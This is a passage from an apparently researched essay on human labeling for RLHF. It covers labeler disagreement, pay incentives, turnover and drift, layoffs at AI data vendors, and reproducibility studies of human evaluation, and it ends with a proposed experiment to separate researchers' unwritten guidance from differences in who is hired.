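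Repeated items help to separate slips from settled opinions, and an option to mark an item as impossible to judge would let labelers point out that the ulcer question has no answer. It is harder to detect whether a person or a chatbot is answering, since a chatbot may give the same answer a person would have given and would also do well on gold questions with obvious answers.

When labelers disagree because the judgment is subjective, better instructions help only if the developer wants everyone to apply one standard. The instructions could get all the labelers to prefer the short answer, but then the developer would no longer learn how many people like warnings.

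Harvey and colleagues report that Zhang, Yang and colleagues, in *The Making of Performative Accuracy in AI Training*, found that managers often treat all low-agreement labels as errors, reject the work of large numbers of labelers and refuse to pay for it. Harvey and colleagues object that this is unfair to the workers and won't fix an ambiguous task. New labelers will also disagree about what a word like "helpful" means.

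### Removal and pay

Removing a labeler makes sense when she isn't reading the items. If she reads them and disagrees, removing her raises the agreement rate by discarding her disagreement, and a manager who sees only the scores can't tell the two cases apart. Stiennon and colleagues dismissed their lowest-performing labelers, but they also talked to labelers about disputed comparisons and paid them by the hour rather than per comparison.

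Other companies pay for each accepted piece of work, as the annotation company in IBM's study did. This discourages careless work, but it also gives labelers a reason to guess what the reviewer wants. Suppose a labeler earns $5 for each accepted label. She thinks the hedged answer is better, but believes there is a 70% chance that the reviewer will accept only the short one. Choosing the hedged answer would earn her $1.50 on average, and choosing the short one $3.50. If she chooses the short one, the acceptance rate rises and nobody learns that she disagreed.

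A bonus for passing a set of gold questions creates a different problem, because labelers know about the test and respond to it. Liu, Cai and colleagues model a company that pays labelers a base wage, plus a bonus if they pass. In their model, as more questions make the test more precise, a labeler can relax until she is only just careful enough to pass. The company's loss, compared with a company that could observe effort directly, therefore shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checked items. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the loss to about 44%. Mistakes in an ordinary statistical test become rare much faster as questions are added.

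Liu, Wang and colleagues show that if pay instead rises steadily with the score, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the same fourfold increase in n would cut it to a quarter. These rates describe what happens as n grows, and don't show which scheme is better with 50 gold questions. Both models also assume that more effort produces better labels, but a labeler who has misunderstood what the researchers want needs an explanation, which a bonus doesn't provide.

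### What labelers know about how they are judged

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, gives the most detailed recent figures on whether labelers understand these checks. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025) announced the report in September 2025. The union (AWU) is part of the Communications Workers of America (CWA) and organizes workers at Google's parent company and its suppliers, while TechEquity is an advocacy group. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 of them. They tested the questions on union members, then shared the survey on social media and through worker networks.

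Only 14% of respondents found their employer's metrics for staying in good standing completely clear, while 50% found them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. As for their training, 15% called it highly effective, 49% moderately effective and 36% not effective. Nearly half (46%) said that at least several times a week they were assigned tasks they weren't adequately trained for, and 13% said this never happened. Employers or platforms had suspended 31% of respondents at some point, and 88% of those went unpaid during the suspension.

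These percentages may well be too high for US data workers in general. People with complaints are more likely to answer a survey like this, especially if they hear about it through a union's contacts. Both organizations also want policymakers to strengthen workers' rights. The respondents worked for 28 vendors in jobs that included rating search results and checking content for safety, so many may never have compared chatbot responses. Still, workers are the best people to ask whether they understood the metrics. Even if the true share who found them very unclear were half what was reported, it would be more than one in six.

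In the interviews, a worker at Telus, a vendor, said that his employer rated him every week on quality-control tasks, but that his training covered only simple cases. A worker at another vendor, GlobalLogic, said she had to be 97% accurate, based on documents that didn't cover the range of AI responses she had to rate. If a check at that standard used 20 questions, a labeler would fail with one miss, and a labeler whose true accuracy was exactly 97% would fail 46% of the time.

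A former worker on Outlier, a platform run by Scale AI, had expertise in business and said that a reviewer without it had marked down one of their responses. The worker could appeal, but said that managers often preferred to avoid the work of an appeal and told people to raise their average by doing more good work. That might raise the worker's score, but the researchers would never hear about the dispute, so they could not correct the reviewer or make a ruling for everyone else.

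## Turnover, changing projects and drift

In the invented calibration session, the team lead reduced the researcher's explanation of her ibuprofen ruling to one sentence in the guidelines. The rest of the explanation will be lost once the people on the call leave the project or forget it.

Suppose a labeler leaves and tells her replacement that the researcher wanted longer answers for people at unusual risk, such as an 82-year-old man. The replacement mostly remembers the man's age. A month later, he tells another newcomer that older users should get the longer answer. When a 70-year-old asks how to rename a file, the newcomer picks a response with three paragraphs about backups. Everyone tried to pass on the ruling faithfully, but it no longer matches what the researcher wanted.

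Labelers were already learning from other labelers in OpenAI's 2019 project. According to Ziegler and colleagues, Scale AI first taught the task to a few trusted labelers. Scale then used the items that several of them agreed on as gold questions for a larger pool of freelancers, and dropped those who did badly on them. Scale only sometimes checked quality against a small number of the researchers' own labels. If the trusted labelers shared a misreading of the task, they would have passed it on to the freelancers through the gold questions.

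Learning from other labelers can lead people away from the researchers' standard. That may have happened with the Reddit summaries, where labelers agreed with each other more often than with the researchers. But it doesn't always happen. When choosing the happiest continuation of a story, labelers agreed with researchers 44% of the time and with each other only 38% of the time.

### A simple model of replacement

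If a vendor replaces a fraction t of a team each month, the share of the team that researchers trained directly after n months is:

(1 − t)^n

If t is 15% and n is 6, this is 0.85⁶, or about 38%. The 15% is an illustration, not a measured rate. The formula assumes that the team stays the same size, that everyone is equally likely to leave, and that researchers train nobody after the first day.

The second assumption probably doesn't hold for real teams, because some people stay for years while others quit within weeks. Suppose half the team never leaves and the vendor refills 30% of the other half's places each month. The vendor still replaces 15% of the team every month, but 56% of the original labelers remain after six months (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7⁶). If a team triples in size, however, the share trained by researchers falls to a third at once, a drop that would take nearly seven months with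 evenly spread turnover of 15% a month.

People who never met the researcher can still know her rulings. Suppose each newcomer learns from a randomly chosen colleague, and a colleague who knows a ruling passes it on correctly with probability k. The share of the team that knows the ruling is then (1 − t(1 − k))^n. With 15% turnover, this gives:

| Chance of passing the ruling on correctly (k) | Share who know it after 6 months | After 12 months |
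|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38% | 14% |
| 50% | 63% | 39% |
| 80% | 83% | 69% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

So most of a team can still know a ruling after a year, even when few of the people who heard it are left, as long as people leave gradually and newcomers have somebody to ask. The table counts only labelers who know the correct version. Some of the remaining 17% in the third row may not know the ruling at all, but others may confidently apply the version about older users.

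### Layoffs, cancelled projects and new vendors

Departures in 2025 and 2026 were often sudden. In September 2025, xAI laid off at least 500 of the people who trained its chatbot Grok, notifying them by email on a Friday night (Reuters, *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators*, 2025). Most were generalists who moved between projects.

Business Insider's *Inside xAI's tumultuous month* reports that the company's Slack had more than 1,500 members before the cuts and about 900 four days later. On the Monday in between, the team's new head, Diego Pasini, told workers that they could "breathe a sigh of relief," and a few hours later the company dismissed more than a hundred others. Several senior employees, including the team's manager, had lost their Slack accounts a few days before the first round. They were probably among the people who knew the most rulings. The company also closed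 many of its public Slack channels, so the remaining workers could no longer look up any rulings recorded there.

Before the cuts, workers had less than a day to take tests that would determine their future roles. In one test, they had to rank posts on X from "Weak" to "Banger." Such a test can change a team's shared taste without anyone announcing a new standard, because people with a different sense of humor may not get the role.

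Pasini planned to make the team ten times larger, so the people who had survived the cuts would have made up a tenth of it at most. That growth doesn't seem to have happened by June 2026, when Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) described a team that included hundreds of experts. By then xAI was replacing Pasini too, with an engineer from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite-internet service.

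More than 200 Google contractors also lost work in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors*, which cites Wired. Managers told some of them that their project was ramping down, but others believed they had lost their jobs for complaining about pay and conditions. Thousands of people rate the output of Google's AI products through the vendor GlobalLogic, according to a Guardian investigation quoted in Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*. Ten of them told the Guardian that they were disillusioned, partly because they worked in silos and faced ever tighter deadlines. A newcomer in a silo has few colleagues to learn from, so k in the model is low.

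Other projects end or change with little warning. Bianet spoke to Deniz, a consultant whose 30-person team at the Russian company Yandex learned by email that their two-year project was over. Victoria, the worker who found her onboarding isolating, saw her project's workforce triple while the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task. Team leads rarely answered questions about guideline changes, and some had "No DMs!" in their profiles. Victoria left after a little over two months, having worked three hours in her last two weeks. If many early workers also left, the newcomers would have had few experienced colleagues to ask.

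A developer can also replace all its labelers at once by changing vendors, as OpenAI and Google reportedly did when they left Scale AI after Meta's investment. The developer can send the new vendor its guidelines the same day, but not what the old labelers remember, and it may not have the old vendor's chat logs. Some labelers work for several vendors and might join the new project, but confidentiality rules could stop them from telling their colleagues what they learned on the old one.

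None of these reports measures how the departures affected the labels. The most relevant evidence is in the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the left-out labelers.

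Accuracy therefore fell by less than three percentage points with new labelers. This suggests that turnover does little harm if replacements go through the same screening and can talk to the same researchers. But all five groups had learned from OpenAI's researchers, so the experiment can't show what happens when labelers learn from other labelers.

### New people, new guidelines or new habits

Labelers' average choices can shift for several reasons, and the average alone doesn't show which. Suppose labelers choose the short answer to medical questions 70% of the time in March and 55% in September. Half the team may have left and been replaced by people who choose the short answer only 40% of the time (0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%). The developer may have revised the guidelines in June. Or the same people, under the same guidelines, may have become more cautious after reading about stomach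 bleeding for six months.

A developer can test whether turnover caused a shift in labels by giving veterans and newcomers the same pairs in the same week. If both groups choose the shorter answer 55% of the time, turnover isn't a good explanation for the shift.

Developers can easily trace changes in the guidelines if they store the version number with every label. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT changed during the project as the researchers gave feedback and better understood what they wanted to measure. At first, labelers had to mark whether a response was potentially harmful. The researchers dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the response, and replaced it with narrower ones, such as whether the response contained violent content.

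When labelers produced training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, but it reversed that order for the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues explain that they really cared about truthfulness and harmlessness, but that putting these first in training would have required difficult decisions about when a model should refuse a request.

A labeler might think the one-line answer about ibuprofen is more helpful and the hedged one is safer. In training, she would choose the one-line answer. In the final evaluation, the instructions let a response win if it was much more helpful and only slightly less harmless, but not in high-stakes areas, which included medical advice. So she would choose the hedged answer. She would have followed her instructions both times, but someone who compared the two labels without the instructions might think she had changed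 her mind.

The same labelers may judge differently under the same guidelines because the model has changed. In an early version of their project, Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to rate responses from 1 to 10, and the scores drifted during training as labelers adjusted to the changing model's output. A summary that earned a 7 when most summaries were bad might earn a 5 once most were decent. A developer who looked only at average scores could then miss an improvement in the model.

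This was one of several problems with the ratings, and the researchers had labelers choose the best of several responses instead. Comparisons remove one kind of drift, because a labeler who has become stricter will be stricter about every response she compares. They don't help if she starts to value different things. Once nearly all the responses are accurate, for example, she might begin to choose by tone.

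Deadlines can have a similar effect. A labeler on a project like Victoria's who suddenly has half the time may stop checking facts and choose whichever response looks tidier. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, more than half of the workers with an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short for accurate work.

### Repeating old items

The direct way to look for drift is to give labelers some of their old items again. Few researchers do this. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, found only 56 such tests in the more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers of the ACL Anthology, though many of those papers would have had no use for one. Even the 56 often provide little evidence about drift. The reports of fifteen lacked the information needed to work out how long the researchers had waited, and most of the others appear to have repeated items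 within the same session, when people may remember their answers.

Abercrombie and colleagues asked crowdworkers to label the same items twice, two weeks apart. There were 50 items for each of four tasks, such as deciding whether a post was offensive. Of the 30 people who began, 16 finished both rounds. They repeated their own label 74.2% of the time, while two different people agreed 66.7% of the time. The researchers had picked items that earlier annotators disagreed about, so people would probably be more consistent on ordinary ones.

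The test was also meant to show whether people disagreed because their opinions differed or because an item was ambiguous. But when experts sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, the categories didn't predict how often people agreed with themselves or with others (p = 0.26). The experts also often disagreed on the categories, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47. Repeating an item can show that a label is unstable, but it may not show the cause.

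A labeler who is partly guessing will change many of her choices when she judges the same pairs again, even if her standards haven't drifted. Suppose she judges 100 old pairs again and changes 26 of her choices. If 13 changes favor the longer answer and 13 the shorter one, she is inconsistent but hasn't drifted. If 20 favor the longer answer and only six the shorter one, she has probably drifted toward longer answers, because chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1% of the time. The pairs need to be a random sample of her old work, because if she had originally chosen the shorter answer in all of them, every change would favor the longer one.

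Old pairs can be easy to recognize. Scale's gold questions for the 2019 project used text from the original model, and Ziegler and colleagues note that the questions became distinguishable from the real work as training changed the model. A labeler who notices that a pair is old may guess that it is a test and take more care over it.

Sometimes the material already contains repeats. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a single annotator labeled the grammar of medieval Latin documents, where stock phrases came up again weeks or months later. The annotator had no record of the earlier decisions. The paper used these phrases to measure consistency, and it treats the result as an upper limit because repeated phrases are the easiest text to label consistently. Chatbot users also ask the same questions in nearly the same words, so a developer could look for repeats in labels it already has. The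 comparison would be rougher, though, because the responses would usually differ.

Researchers should judge old items again too. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, such as "exchange" or "return." The expert did this three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The segments began in similar places each time (kappa between 0.47 and 0.73), but the labels changed a great deal (kappa between 0.17 and 0.29). The expert had designed the labels, so unfamiliarity can't explain the changes.

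That is one person on a task with no definitions or right answers, and choosing between two chatbot responses is much more constrained. But a researcher who rules on hedging in March may rule differently in September. If the labelers repeat old items and she doesn't, those who still follow her March ruling will appear to have drifted from her.

Changes in labelers' judgments can also be improvements. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), the same annotators label the same texts before and after the main work. If their second answers are closer to those the researchers chose after careful discussion, the annotators have probably learned something.

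### The case for new labelers

A stable team has advantages, and OpenAI rehired many of its summary labelers for a later project. But people who have worked together for two years may share habits that no researcher asked for. Harvey and colleagues note that annotators can agree with each other while applying the same flawed assumptions. A test that repeats old items won't reveal those assumptions, because the team will make the same mistake both times.

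The risk is greatest when the same labelers train a model and then judge it. Ziegler and colleagues did this with Scale's labelers and called it "perilous," because training rewards the model for exploiting quirks in how those labelers judge. The labelers preferred one model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, which worried the researchers.

New freelancers might not have helped, since they would have learned the task from gold questions the trusted labelers had made. Newcomers need to learn from someone outside the old team to avoid picking up its habits. The unscreened labelers who judged InstructGPT came closer to this. They reached a similar verdict to the regular team's, which is some evidence that the team's habits had not distorted the overall result.

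A developer could keep a stable team for most of the labeling and still learn from each newcomer. Before anyone on the team talks to her, she could read the guidelines and judge 50 pairs that the veterans have already settled. Where she disagrees with them, she may have made a mistake, the veterans may know a ruling that nobody wrote down, or they may have picked up a habit. The researcher can go through those pairs with her, add any missing rulings to the guidelines, and tell the veterans about the habits.

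## Whether the same instructions produce the same labels

Two laboratories that start from the same written guidelines will screen their own labelers, make their own rulings and lose some of those rulings as people leave. Their labels will probably differ on some borderline cases. A test would need to show how large the differences are and whether they come from unwritten guidance or from something more ordinary, such as hiring different people. In the closest existing experiment, six pairs of researchers started from the same three definitions, and each pair worked out the rest on its own.

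### Six pairs of researchers and three definitions

In *Common Law Annotations*, Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) had the pairs score replies in short written conversations. Most of the replies came from chatbots of the time, such as GPT-3, and the rest from people. The pairs scored each reply from 1 to 5 for appropriateness (how well it suits the context), information content (how much information it conveys) and humanlikeness (how plausibly a human could have produced it). The researchers kept the definitions this short so that the pairs would have to develop their own rules. The title compares these rules to common law, which develops from rulings on earlier cases and so differs between countries.

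Each pair first spent half an hour discussing how to score. Each member then scored 50 replies alone, and the pair discussed their disagreements in a recorded video call of up to 30 minutes. Groups 1 and 2 rescored the same 50 replies in a new order, and kept alternating between discussion and scoring until their kappa, averaged over the three qualities, passed 0.7. They then did the same with 50 new replies. Groups 3 to 6 moved on to new replies after every discussion, whether or not they agreed. At the end, everyone scored another 400 replies, and each pair wrote its guidelines.

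Groups 1 and 2 both passed 0.7. But on all three qualities, the members of each pair agreed more with each other than with the other pair. The two pairs, which had never been in contact, came closest to each other on appropriateness.

The 0.7 probably overstates how well the pairs agreed. Agreement dropped when Groups 1 and 2 started on new replies, and they passed the threshold only when they scored those replies again after discussing them. Groups 3 to 6, who never scored the same replies twice, never reached 0.7. Lee and colleagues conclude that repetition helped the groups retain the rules. Groups 1 and 2 may also have remembered what they had agreed on, as OpenAI's researchers may have remembered their decisions about the comparisons they had discussed.

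### How the pairs came to score different things

Group 1 took information content to mean how specific a reply was. Under its guidelines, "How so?" scores 1 because it could follow almost any remark. Group 2 judged it by how much of the question the reply covered, whether the information was valid, and how many sentences there were, with four or more counting as long. In one of Group 1's worked examples, a conversation about fruit, the second speaker replies that he has noticed the drop in quality too, and Group 1 gave this reply a 5. Under Group 2's guidelines, a single sentence with so little in it would probably get a 2.

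The groups also judged humanlikeness differently. Groups 3 and 6 looked only at the reply, so one that repeated the other speaker's words exactly could score high, while Groups 4 and 5 read it in context and gave such a reply a lower score. For information content, Groups 3 and 6 counted new information, but Groups 4 and 5 gave at least a 3 to a relevant reply with nothing new in it. In the fourth round, one member of Group 5 had a kappa of 0.39 on information content with a member of Group 4, but no more than 0.09 with any of the four people in Groups 3 and 6.

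These readings changed which chatbot looked best. Of the ten sources of replies, GPT-3 had the highest average for information content in Group 4's ratings and the second lowest in Group 6's. The groups understood appropriateness in much the same way, and GPT-3 ranked first on it in five groups' ratings and second in the remaining group's.

The last four pairs ended up with roughly two readings of "information content". One more sentence in the definition about whether to judge the reply in context might have resolved the difference. The pairs stated their readings on their calls, so someone could have written down much of what the definitions left out.

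Lee and colleagues argue that raising agreement within groups can make the groups diverge, but their results support a slightly weaker claim. Agreement between Groups 3 to 6 on information content and humanlikeness stayed low through all five rounds. If discussion had driven the groups apart, that agreement should have started higher and fallen. Every pair also talked before scoring anything, so nobody knows how far apart the groups would have been without discussion.

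### What crowdworkers did with the written guidelines

Lee and colleagues then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to score the same 400 replies using the pairs' guidelines. The workers took no part in the discussions, but the researchers screened those for Groups 1 and 2. For these groups, ten workers each took a trial task, and only those whose average kappa with the researchers exceeded 0.7 continued, which left three workers for Group 1 and four for Group 2. The researchers therefore passed on part of their standard by selecting workers who agreed with them, as OpenAI did when it screened labelers for InstructGPT.

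To interpret the results, it helps to compare agreement between groups with agreement inside them. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, do this with the following formula:

relative agreement = kappa between groups / √(kappa within one group × kappa within the other)

People from different groups agree as much as people from the same group do when the value is 1, and no more than expected by chance when it is 0. The last row of the table shows the formula's result for the workers' scores.

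| Kappa among crowdworkers | Appropriateness | Information content | Humanlikeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within Group 1 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Within Group 2 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Between the groups | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Relative agreement | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.38 |

Only humanlikeness shows a large difference between the groups. On information content, where the two sets of guidelines differ most plainly, workers agreed about as poorly with members of their own group as with members of the other. Kappas this close to zero are too imprecise to support a firm conclusion, but they don't suggest that the two groups applied different rules. Counting sentences is easy, so workers who followed Group 2's guidelines closely should have reached a kappa above 0.20.

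Average kappa across the three qualities was 0.22 among Group 1's workers and 0.36 among Group 2's. Part of the fall from 0.7 is arithmetic, so judgment lost in writing can't explain all of it. Kappa behaves much like a correlation when two people use a scale in the same way. If two workers each agree with a researcher at 0.7, and their departures from her scores are independent, they should agree with each other at about 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

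Some workers probably passed the trial task by luck, which could account for some of the remaining fall. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, recruited workers on the same marketplace to judge summaries. Even after 40 ratings from each worker, the confidence interval for kappa ran from 0.09 to 0.42.

The workers also labeled under different conditions from the researchers. A task of 55 replies paid $6.25 and took about 25 minutes in a pilot, or about 27 seconds per reply to read the conversation and give three scores. The workers used a web form, while the researchers had entered their scores in a spreadsheet. The researchers had also co-written the paper, so they had their own reasons to care about the result.

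Still, the other groups' results suggest that the written guidelines did leave out some of the researchers' judgment. Among the researchers, Groups 4 and 5 had agreed on information content and disagreed with Group 6. But the workers given Group 5's guidelines agreed more with Group 6's workers (kappa 0.27) than with Group 4's (0.17). Group 5 had written little more than a list of features that should raise or lower a score, and the list evidently didn't convey the interpretation the group shared with Group 4.

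Group 4's workers agreed with one another at 0.46, 0.54 and 0.56, the best overall result of any group. Its guidelines work almost like a lookup table. A labeler decides whether the reply makes sense, relates to the conversation and repeats anything, and then reads off the score. The rules were easy for workers to apply the same way partly because they left out much of what humanlikeness means. For example, a natural remark on another subject scores 1 for humanlikeness.

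The experiment's plan included a step that could have helped show whether the workers' low agreement came from judgment the guidelines left out or from the change of workforce. Each researcher was to score 50 replies with their own guidelines and 50 with the guidelines of each of two other groups. If a member of Group 1 could reproduce Group 2's scores using Group 2's guidelines, those guidelines would have left out little of Group 2's judgment, and the workers' low agreement would need another explanation. Lee and colleagues don't report the results.

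The experiment also differs from RLHF in other ways. The pairs shared three one-line definitions, whereas real guidelines can cover many corner cases. Fuller guidelines would have said whether to judge a reply in context, though they would have had their own borderline cases. The pairs were also asked to increase their agreement, which gave them a reason to adopt any convenient rule, such as counting sentences, whereas a developer also has to consider its product. Finally, the pairs rated single replies, while RLHF labelers usually choose between two, so differences in strictness matter less in RLHF.

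### Repeating an evaluation in another laboratory

The ReproHum project gives evidence about fuller instructions. Language-technology laboratories around the world repeated published studies in which people had judged the output of language systems. The laboratories received the original authors' materials but had to send any questions to the project's coordinators rather than to the authors. They were in roughly the same position as a laboratory that has another's guidelines but cannot ask the people who wrote them.

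The coordinators first tried to resolve every unclear detail of the original studies, but gave up because this was infeasible. In later rounds, the laboratories drafted a solution for each unclear point, and the coordinators chose one version for everyone repeating that study. Two laboratories without a coordinator might have resolved these points differently, so the repeats may understate how much independent teams would differ.

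*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest results. It uses CV*, the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, corrected for small samples, to measure how much the systems' average scores varied between studies. It rates values up to about 10 as good, about 10 to 30 as medium, and higher values as poor.

| What people judged | How they answered | People in the original / repeats | CV* | Did the ranking of systems hold? |
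|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of a summary | Best and worst of four | 7 / 7 | 1.1 | Yes |
| Closeness in meaning | One of two | unknown / 120 / 120 | 4.1 | Yes, in both repeats |
| Readability of a question and answer | 1 to 5 | 5 / 5 | 25.9 | Yes |
| Preservation of meaning | 0 to 100 | 6 / 6 | 29.9 | For 6 of 15 pairs of systems |
| Overall quality of a summary | Ranking two | 4 / 4 / 4 | 33.9 | In one of two repeats |
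| Factual errors in a definition | Yes or no | 2 / 2 | 58.7 | For 1 of 3 pairs of systems |

From 2023 to 2025, laboratories repeated 26 such sets of judgments. CV* was below 10 for eight of them, between 10 and 30 for 13, and above 30 for five. The same instructions therefore often, but not reliably, produced similar averages in a different laboratory.

The readability study shows why choices may repeat better than ratings. The second group of people scored every system lower than the first group had, but ranked the systems in the same order. Across all 26 sets, judgments that compared outputs had an average CV* of 16, against 23 for direct ratings. This is good news for RLHF, but the overall-quality study, which most resembles an RLHF comparison, is less reassuring. One laboratory confirmed the original winner, while the other preferred its rival by an average rank of 1.46 to 1.49, a margin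 so small that a few judgments could have reversed it.

The laboratories' own reports show that a failed reproduction is hard to explain. Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, had people rank explanations of fact-checking verdicts for 40 claims, and their results supported the original conclusions. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser, in *ReproHum #0927-03*, could not reproduce an evaluation of how fluent generated text was. They had limited information about the original study and no access to its participants, so either the missing information or the change of participants could explain the failure. The same doubt applies to Lee and colleagues' results with crowdworkers.

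### How averages hide disagreement

ReproHum compares average scores, which can be stable even when individuals disagree a lot. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (Inel, Draws and Aroyo, 2023) analyzes a task that crowdworkers did three times, at least three months apart. In each round, 15 people watched a short news video and picked the relevant concepts from a list. Agreement between individuals was low, with Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa) between 0.25 and 0.44. Yet the share of people who picked each concept correlated at 0.85 or more between any two rounds.

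A standard formula shows that averaging is enough to explain this. If two groups come from the same population, the expected correlation between their averages is:

k × a / (1 + (k − 1) × a)

Here a is the agreement between individuals and k is the number of people who judge each item. With 15 people and an agreement of 0.42, the formula gives a correlation of 0.92, and the observed figure for lists of mixed concepts was 0.90. With 15 people and an agreement of 0.28, it gives 0.85, and the observed figures for lists of organizations were 0.85 to 0.87. With only two people and an agreement of 0.42, it gives 0.59.

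A repeat with very few people can fail even if both laboratories do everything the same way. The study of factual errors had two people in each laboratory. Both people found errors in 16% of one system's definitions in the original, and in 57% in the repeat. This difference may be due more to the four individuals than to the laboratories. Of the 26 sets in ReproHum, 14 used at least seven people, and CV* was below 23 in 13 of those.

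Huidrom and Belz (2025) looked for another way to identify unusual groups. They took cases where two laboratories had repeated the same study and got contradictory results, and had several language models judge the same material. The models agreed strongly with one another and with one of the laboratories. The other laboratory may have had an unusual sample of people, but language models can share a bias, so their agreement doesn't prove which laboratory was right.

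In RLHF, often only one labeler judges each pair. Two such datasets would differ on many pairs even if the same laboratory had collected both. Individual labelers are also inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that the median annotator in PRISM gave conflicting scores, at least 15 points apart, on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they had rated. Some of those differences may be reasonable, since the prompts were not identical. To compare two laboratories, researchers would need to compare whole categories of pairs, such as hedged medical answers, so that individual slips average out.

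### Groups that agree only among themselves

Slips can't explain why two groups would each agree well internally but not with each other. Lee and colleagues cite SummEval, a 2021 study of summaries, as an example. Its crowdworkers agreed reasonably well with each other, and so did its experts, but the two groups' scores didn't correlate.

Zhang and colleagues found a milder version of this when they tried to recruit better workers. They tested 200 people and kept 12. The two workers who agreed most had a kappa of 0.55, while three researchers who did the same task reached only 0.27. But the workers matched expert judgments on part of the data less well than the team had hoped. The team had found workers who agreed with one another but still needed training in what the experts considered correct, though experts who disagree among themselves are a difficult standard to match.

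Wong and colleagues provide the clearest example, from a task with no researchers' discussions that could explain the results. They compared people in three cities who had used the same platform and form to label the emotions in the same videos of faces. The table shows the results for four of the emotions in two of the cities.

| Emotion | Kappa in Mexico City | Kappa in Kuala Lumpur | Kappa between the cities | Relative agreement |
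|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Sadness | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| Contentment | 0.45 | 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Contemplation | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

People within each city labeled contentment in faces fairly consistently, but the two cities agreed with each other no better than chance. They did agree about which faces showed love. Hiring from different places can therefore produce the pattern that Lee and colleagues found, at least for some words. Labelers from different places might agree about what is "helpful" in most conversations, but differ by location when the question is how much caution is polite.

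In Kuala Lumpur, people agreed on contemplation at 0.75, while agreement in the other two cities was 0.12 or less. The expression may be more familiar there. People there may also have picked up a shared convention through earlier work, in which case the difference would be closer to a ruling than to a cultural difference.

### Weighing the explanations

Many things other than a researcher's rulings can change labels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists culture, expertise, fatigue and interface design among them. These factors don't all affect agreement in the same way. Careless or inconsistent labelers agree less with everyone, including others in their own group, so carelessness that is equally common in both groups can't produce a gap between them.

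Carelessness may well explain much of the low agreement among Lee and colleagues' crowdworkers, even though the study included attention checks. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 62 of the 200 workers failed such a check, and excluding them raised average agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.25 to 0.41. One worker who passed the screening then submitted most tasks faster than a person could read the article. But Groups 1 and 2 were researchers who worked until they passed a demanding threshold, so carelessness is a poor explanation for the gap between them.

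The interface doesn't explain that gap well either, since both pairs used the same kind of spreadsheet. It could matter more between laboratories that built their own labeling tools. In six of the eight ReproHum sets with a CV* below 10, people had at most three answers to choose from, which suggests that part of the disagreement elsewhere came from how people used longer scales.

The remaining explanations are the people and their conversations. Each group had only two members, who might have shared a taste before they met. The best evidence against this is the recordings, which show the pairs settling on rules as they talked. It is also unlikely that both members of Group 2 already believed that four sentences make a reply informative. Discussion therefore probably produced much of the gap between the researchers.

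Two laboratories could get different labels from the same instructions because of what their researchers told labelers in conversation or because of whom they hired, and the remedy depends on the cause. If conversation caused the difference, a developer needs to find out what its researchers have been telling labelers. If the labelers come from different places, more detailed rulings may help only a little, and the developer has to decide whose sense of politeness it wants.

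### An experiment that would separate them

A data vendor could test the claim by recruiting 100 labelers and assigning them at random to two research teams from different laboratories. Everyone would get the same full guidelines, pay, deadlines and labeling tool. Half of each team's labelers would only read the guidelines. The other half would also have a weekly call and a chat room with the team's researchers, who could make any rulings they liked but could not change the guidelines. After a month, all 100 would judge the same new pairs alone.

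| Result on the new pairs | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| High agreement everywhere | The guidelines are enough for these pairs, or the teams happen to want the same thing |
| Low agreement everywhere, with no gap between teams | Carelessness, unclear guidelines or differences between individuals |
| A gap between teams only among labelers who talked to researchers | The researchers' unwritten guidance changed the labels |
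| A gap between teams in both halves | A flaw in the experiment, such as labelers passing on what they heard on the calls |

Repeating some of the pairs two weeks later would show how much of the disagreement comes from inconsistent labelers.

Agreement rates would be a poor way to measure the gap between the teams. Suppose a share p of one team and a share q of the other pick the shorter response in a given pair. If labelers choose independently, the average agreement rate within the teams exceeds the rate between them by exactly (p − q)². If 80% of one team and 40% of the other pick the one-line answer about ibuprofen, two labelers agree 60% of the time on average within a team and 44% of the time across teams, a difference of 16 points. If the shares are 80% and 60%, the difference is only four points, which a vendor could easily dismiss as noise.

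Comparing the shares themselves, separately for each kind of question, would be better. Averaging over all kinds of questions could hide differences between the groups, because a team that prefers shorter medical answers might prefer longer answers about code. With 25 labelers in each group, a 40-point difference on a single pair is about three times its standard error. Confirming a 20-point difference would take several similar pairs.

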